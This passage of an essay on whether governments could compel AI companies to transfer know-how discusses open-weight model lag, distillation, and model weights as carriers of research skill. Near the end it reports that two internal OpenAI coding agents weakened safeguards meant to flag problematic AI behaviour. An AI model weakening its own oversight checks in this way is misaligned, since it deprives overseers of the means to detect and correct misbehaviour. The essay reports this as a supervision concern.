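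Most of these claims are about files, partly because copying a file leaves evidence. An engineer who remembers that a certain setting caused trouble leaves no such evidence, and the law generally lets her take her general skill to a new employer. Toner notes that researchers who change jobs often carry algorithmic secrets between companies in their heads. The lawsuits therefore can't show how much of the know-how that moves is tacit. But AI companies consider their written records valuable enough to sue over, which is some reason to expect a disclosure order to be useful.

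### Two and a half months of foresight

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has tried to estimate how much outsiders are missing. He compared a job at a frontier company, with all the private information that comes with it, to a crystal ball showing what he would otherwise know *n* months later. He guessed that the two would be equally useful when *n* was about 2.5. He says this is close to the median view of the company staff he asked, though he would like someone to carry out a proper survey.

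The number is small because Shlegeris thinks companies have few important secrets. An employee learns mainly about one company and, like everyone else, has to wait for news of the others. Past secrets also came out fairly soon. OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which tell a developer how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more data, before Google DeepMind published them. OpenAI kept its first reasoning model secret for about ten months. Shlegeris suspects there are fewer such secrets now, mainly because open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are not far behind the best closed ones.

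However, Shlegeris was asking which knowledge would help him make AI safer, rather than help someone build a model. He ranks algorithms and network designs as the least important kind of inside knowledge, because most of what researchers know about the risk of misbehaving models does not depend on such details. A developer would rank them much higher. When the DAPO researchers could not at first match DeepSeek's score, for example, they suspected that details of this sort were missing.

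He is also unusually well informed for an outsider, since he regularly talks to researchers at frontier companies and hears their rumours. A government department without those contacts would have more to learn. Someone who could read next year's papers in a crystal ball would still need practice to learn how to keep a training run going.

### How far behind the open models are

Several groups measure the lag that Shlegeris relies on. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, counting the days that open-weight models took to match scores frontier models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

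The answer depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's findings since 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only computer security. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data on how long a task models can complete.

| What the test covers | Published | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General index (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
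| General index (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | About 4 months |
| Length of task (Mozilla) | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Computer security (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Public tests seem to understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a lag of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not.

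All these figures also start from the day a company releases a model. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, so anyone who matched GPT-4 three months after its release was about ten months behind. Shlegeris thinks competition has since shortened such delays, but expects them to grow again if one company pulls well ahead.

Even an accurate lag would be a poor measure of know-how, because it also depends on computing power. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined, according to Epoch AI. A follower with all of Anthropic's methods and a tenth of its computing power would still fall behind, so differences in computing make the know-how gap look bigger than it is. Distillation makes the gap look smaller, because a developer can raise its scores by training on a better model's outputs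 without learning the methods that produced that model. Shlegeris concedes in a footnote that open-weight developers probably do this a lot, and that their algorithms are therefore further behind than their scores suggest.

Two models show how strong these effects can be. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it scored 150.0 on the general index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later in January 2026, scored 148.2. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many.

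If the computing needed halves every eight months, the rate RAND cited, a delay that long would reduce the requirement by a factor of about 1.6, leaving a factor of seven unexplained. Moonshot may have had better methods, made heavy use of distillation or tuned its model to the tests. The estimate for GPT-5 is also speculative and could be too high. It is impossible to tell from the lag whether Moonshot knew more than OpenAI about efficient training or had borrowed the results of what OpenAI knew.

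The lag limits how much time an order could save some recipients. If an experienced developer can reach the holder's current level in three to ten months without its cooperation, even a perfect transfer could save no more time than that. Grimbledon was in a similar position with the double discharge laser. The limit does not apply to an inexperienced recipient, and it would rise if the holder stopped selling access to its models, because followers could no longer copy the models' outputs.

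It is also unclear how much followers know about the leaders' methods. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. Leaders and followers both keep their data recipes secret, so several developers have probably worked out recipes of similar quality independently.

### What a model's outputs convey

Distillation began as a way to make small models out of large ones. In the original method, which Google researchers published in 2015, the small "student" model learns to match all the probabilities that the large "teacher" gives to the possible answers. If the teacher gives answer *i* the probability *p*ᵢ and the student gives it *q*ᵢ, the student's error is

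−Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

added up over every possible answer. The student therefore learns which wrong answers the teacher considered nearly right. Companies still use distillation on their own models, and Toner gives the example of Google's fast, cheap Gemini Flash models.

An outsider usually gets only text from a commercial model. It can send the model many questions and train its own model on the replies, but each reply shows only one choice of words, not the alternatives. Learning this way is slower, and some specialists say it should not count as distillation at all, but it can work well. Qwen2.5-32B scored 47 on the AIME mathematics test after DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning, and 72.6 when DeepSeek instead trained it on examples written by R1. R1 itself scored 79.8. According to Epoch AI, training on R1's examples took only about 4 billion tokens of text.

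The student model therefore did much better by copying R1's answers than by repeating R1's method, and a developer could have copied the answers without understanding reinforcement learning. But the result depended on R1 having already learned by that method, and on text that showed its full reasoning. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning of its commercial models and shows customers a summary.

Smaller student models learned less. A student with 1.5 billion weights scored 83.9 on school and competition maths problems, where R1 scored 97.3, but only 33.8 on advanced science questions, where R1 scored 71.5. Distillation seems to preserve narrow skills better than broad knowledge.

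The outputs show how the finished model answers, but they also leave out most of what a developer needs to make the next one: the data recipe, the training environments, the code that runs thousands of processors and the experiments that failed. Epoch AI points out that a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error to reason well in many settings, so a developer still needs its own environments and the skill to run them. Its rough guess is that distillation cuts the computing power needed severalfold, but not tenfold.

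In early 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges that it judged to be attempts at distillation. Toner told the senators that effort on this scale suggests at least some benefit, but that public information does not show how much. She thought it unlikely that distillation was the main reason Chinese companies follow American ones so closely. She considered several other causes at least as important, including original work by Chinese researchers and secrets obtained by other means, such as hacking and insiders. In 2023, for example, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology.

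Her judgement fits the Kimi comparison, in which distillation as useful as several times the computing power could explain much of the gap, but a developer would still need to be good at everything else. It also suggests an order that would be easy to carry out. A government could require a company to let a named recipient train on its model's outputs, which the company's terms of service normally forbid, and to supply the model's full reasoning and probabilities. An inspector could easily check whether the recipient had received them. A recipient that already had the weights would not need this order, because it could run the model and produce as many outputs as it liked.

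### A research assistant in a file

The weights of a frontier model may also contain research skill, since developers train their models to write code, run experiments and diagnose faults. A copy of the weights has the same abilities as the original, so an order for the weights would then deliver something like a research staff. The recipient could run as many copies as its computers allowed, without the risk of resignations that comes with hired engineers. The order would avoid the limits on compelling engineers because it would compel only the delivery of a file.

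The machines that automated skilled technicians' work on the polymerase chain reaction carried out one procedure, but a model that can do research could help its new owner develop methods the old owner never had.

The best public evidence of how skilled the models are is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), which estimates how often OpenAI's agents completed tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures.

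| Task | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | Not given | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that serves models to users | Not given | 25% (August to October) |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better choices could account for some of the improvement.

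The 79 per cent figure matters because watching a training run was one of the jobs that seemed to depend most on experience. A recipient with these agents would need fewer people who had seen many loss curves, but it would still need some. An agent with a 79 per cent chance of handling each problem would get through ten unrelated problems in a row without help less than one time in ten. Spotting a problem is also easier than deciding, as Marin's team had to, whether to change the optimizer or the network.

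The much lower figure for serving code may reflect how closely it depends on a company's own chips, software and traffic. Serving code may also be harder to write, since it has to be fast as well as correct. The published success rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

Agents are beginning to contribute ideas as well as labour. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff credited people with the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for pretraining its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They still complained about the agents' research judgement. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that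 the agents' weights carry a good deal of what a research team does.

Running the agents would be expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent use a day in October at list prices. At that rate, a recipient with 100 researchers working 250 days a year would need about $60 million worth a year, although it would pay less than that because it would cover only the computing and not the developer's profit.

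### From a paper to a working result

OpenAI's agents were working at OpenAI, where they could read its code and its engineers could correct them. Agents tested on reproducing published research are closer to the recipient's position, since they have only what the researchers chose to release.

In PaperBench, which OpenAI published in April 2025, agents had to repeat the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. The best agent at the time scored 21 per cent. Machine-learning PhD students and graduates scored about 41 per cent on three of the papers after 48 hours. In CORE-Bench, from researchers at Princeton, agents are given a paper's code and data and have to get them running. Sayash Kapoor, one of its creators, declared the benchmark solved in December 2025 after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95 per cent.

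The difference between the scores reflects more than the value of having the code, because Opus 4.5 was a much newer model than the ones in the PaperBench study. Both results are also now old. But the CORE-Bench result shows that by the end of 2025 an agent could do nearly all the routine work of getting somebody else's research code to run. Kang found only a modest gain in citations for papers with code, perhaps because using unfamiliar code took so much effort, which agents reduce.

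An order for weights alone could miss performance that depends on scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools. In the same test, Opus 4.5 scored 42 per cent with the researchers' own scaffolding and 78 per cent with Anthropic's. The second score rose to 95 per cent when Kapoor corrected faults in the marking. An order should therefore cover the scaffolding as well.

### Skill without local knowledge

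The main objection to treating weights as a carrier of know-how is that general skill does not include knowledge of one company's systems and history. A brilliant new engineer at Intel would not have known which pipe bends mattered. Similarly, an agent that understands training in general does not know why a particular developer dropped a data source three years ago, unless somebody wrote it down or the developer trained the agent on its own records.

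Coding tests give this objection some support. *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026) has agents change established open-source programs and judges the results by criteria written with the programs' maintainers. The top model in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5 per cent. Cognition reports that models struggle to infer what users want, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term effects of a change. Such constraints are the kind of thing a team knows but doesn't record. Cognition sells a coding agent and has an interest in presenting the remaining problems as ones it can solve, but the maintainers' criteria are still a reasonable test of local knowledge. A frontier company's private code would probably be harder still, because models are less likely to have seen similar code.

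Local knowledge matters less if the recipient doesn't need to do things the holder's way. A recipient with good agents could build its own training system and find out by experiment which data and settings work. It would need computing power to make up for the know-how it lacks. This would be expensive, because experiments already take up most of the computing that AI companies buy.

If the recipient also has the holder's files, the agents make those files more useful. Fong could not search Intel's archive of past decisions, but an agent can read a whole archive of experiment logs and chat messages and connect a strange result with a remark from two years earlier. It would still miss anything nobody had written down, and it might repeat a confident claim that the staff had long known to be wrong.

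The recipient would have to supervise the agents too. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI. OpenAI noticed, but a new recipient of the weights would have less experience of how the model misbehaves, and might lack the holder's monitoring tools unless the order included them.

Agents may also make being late a greater disadvantage. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. The 95 per cent range is 1.5 to 2.8, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. At 1.9 times the old pace, a follower four months behind lacks progress that used to take nearly eight months. The gap in knowledge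 can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same, and model weights obtained after a long court case would be worth less than they would be after the same delay today.

A government could test how much local knowledge was missing before trying to compel anyone to teach. It could give the transferred agents the holder's files and ask them to repeat a small training run whose results the holder had recorded. Each failure would give the recipient a specific question to ask the holder's staff.
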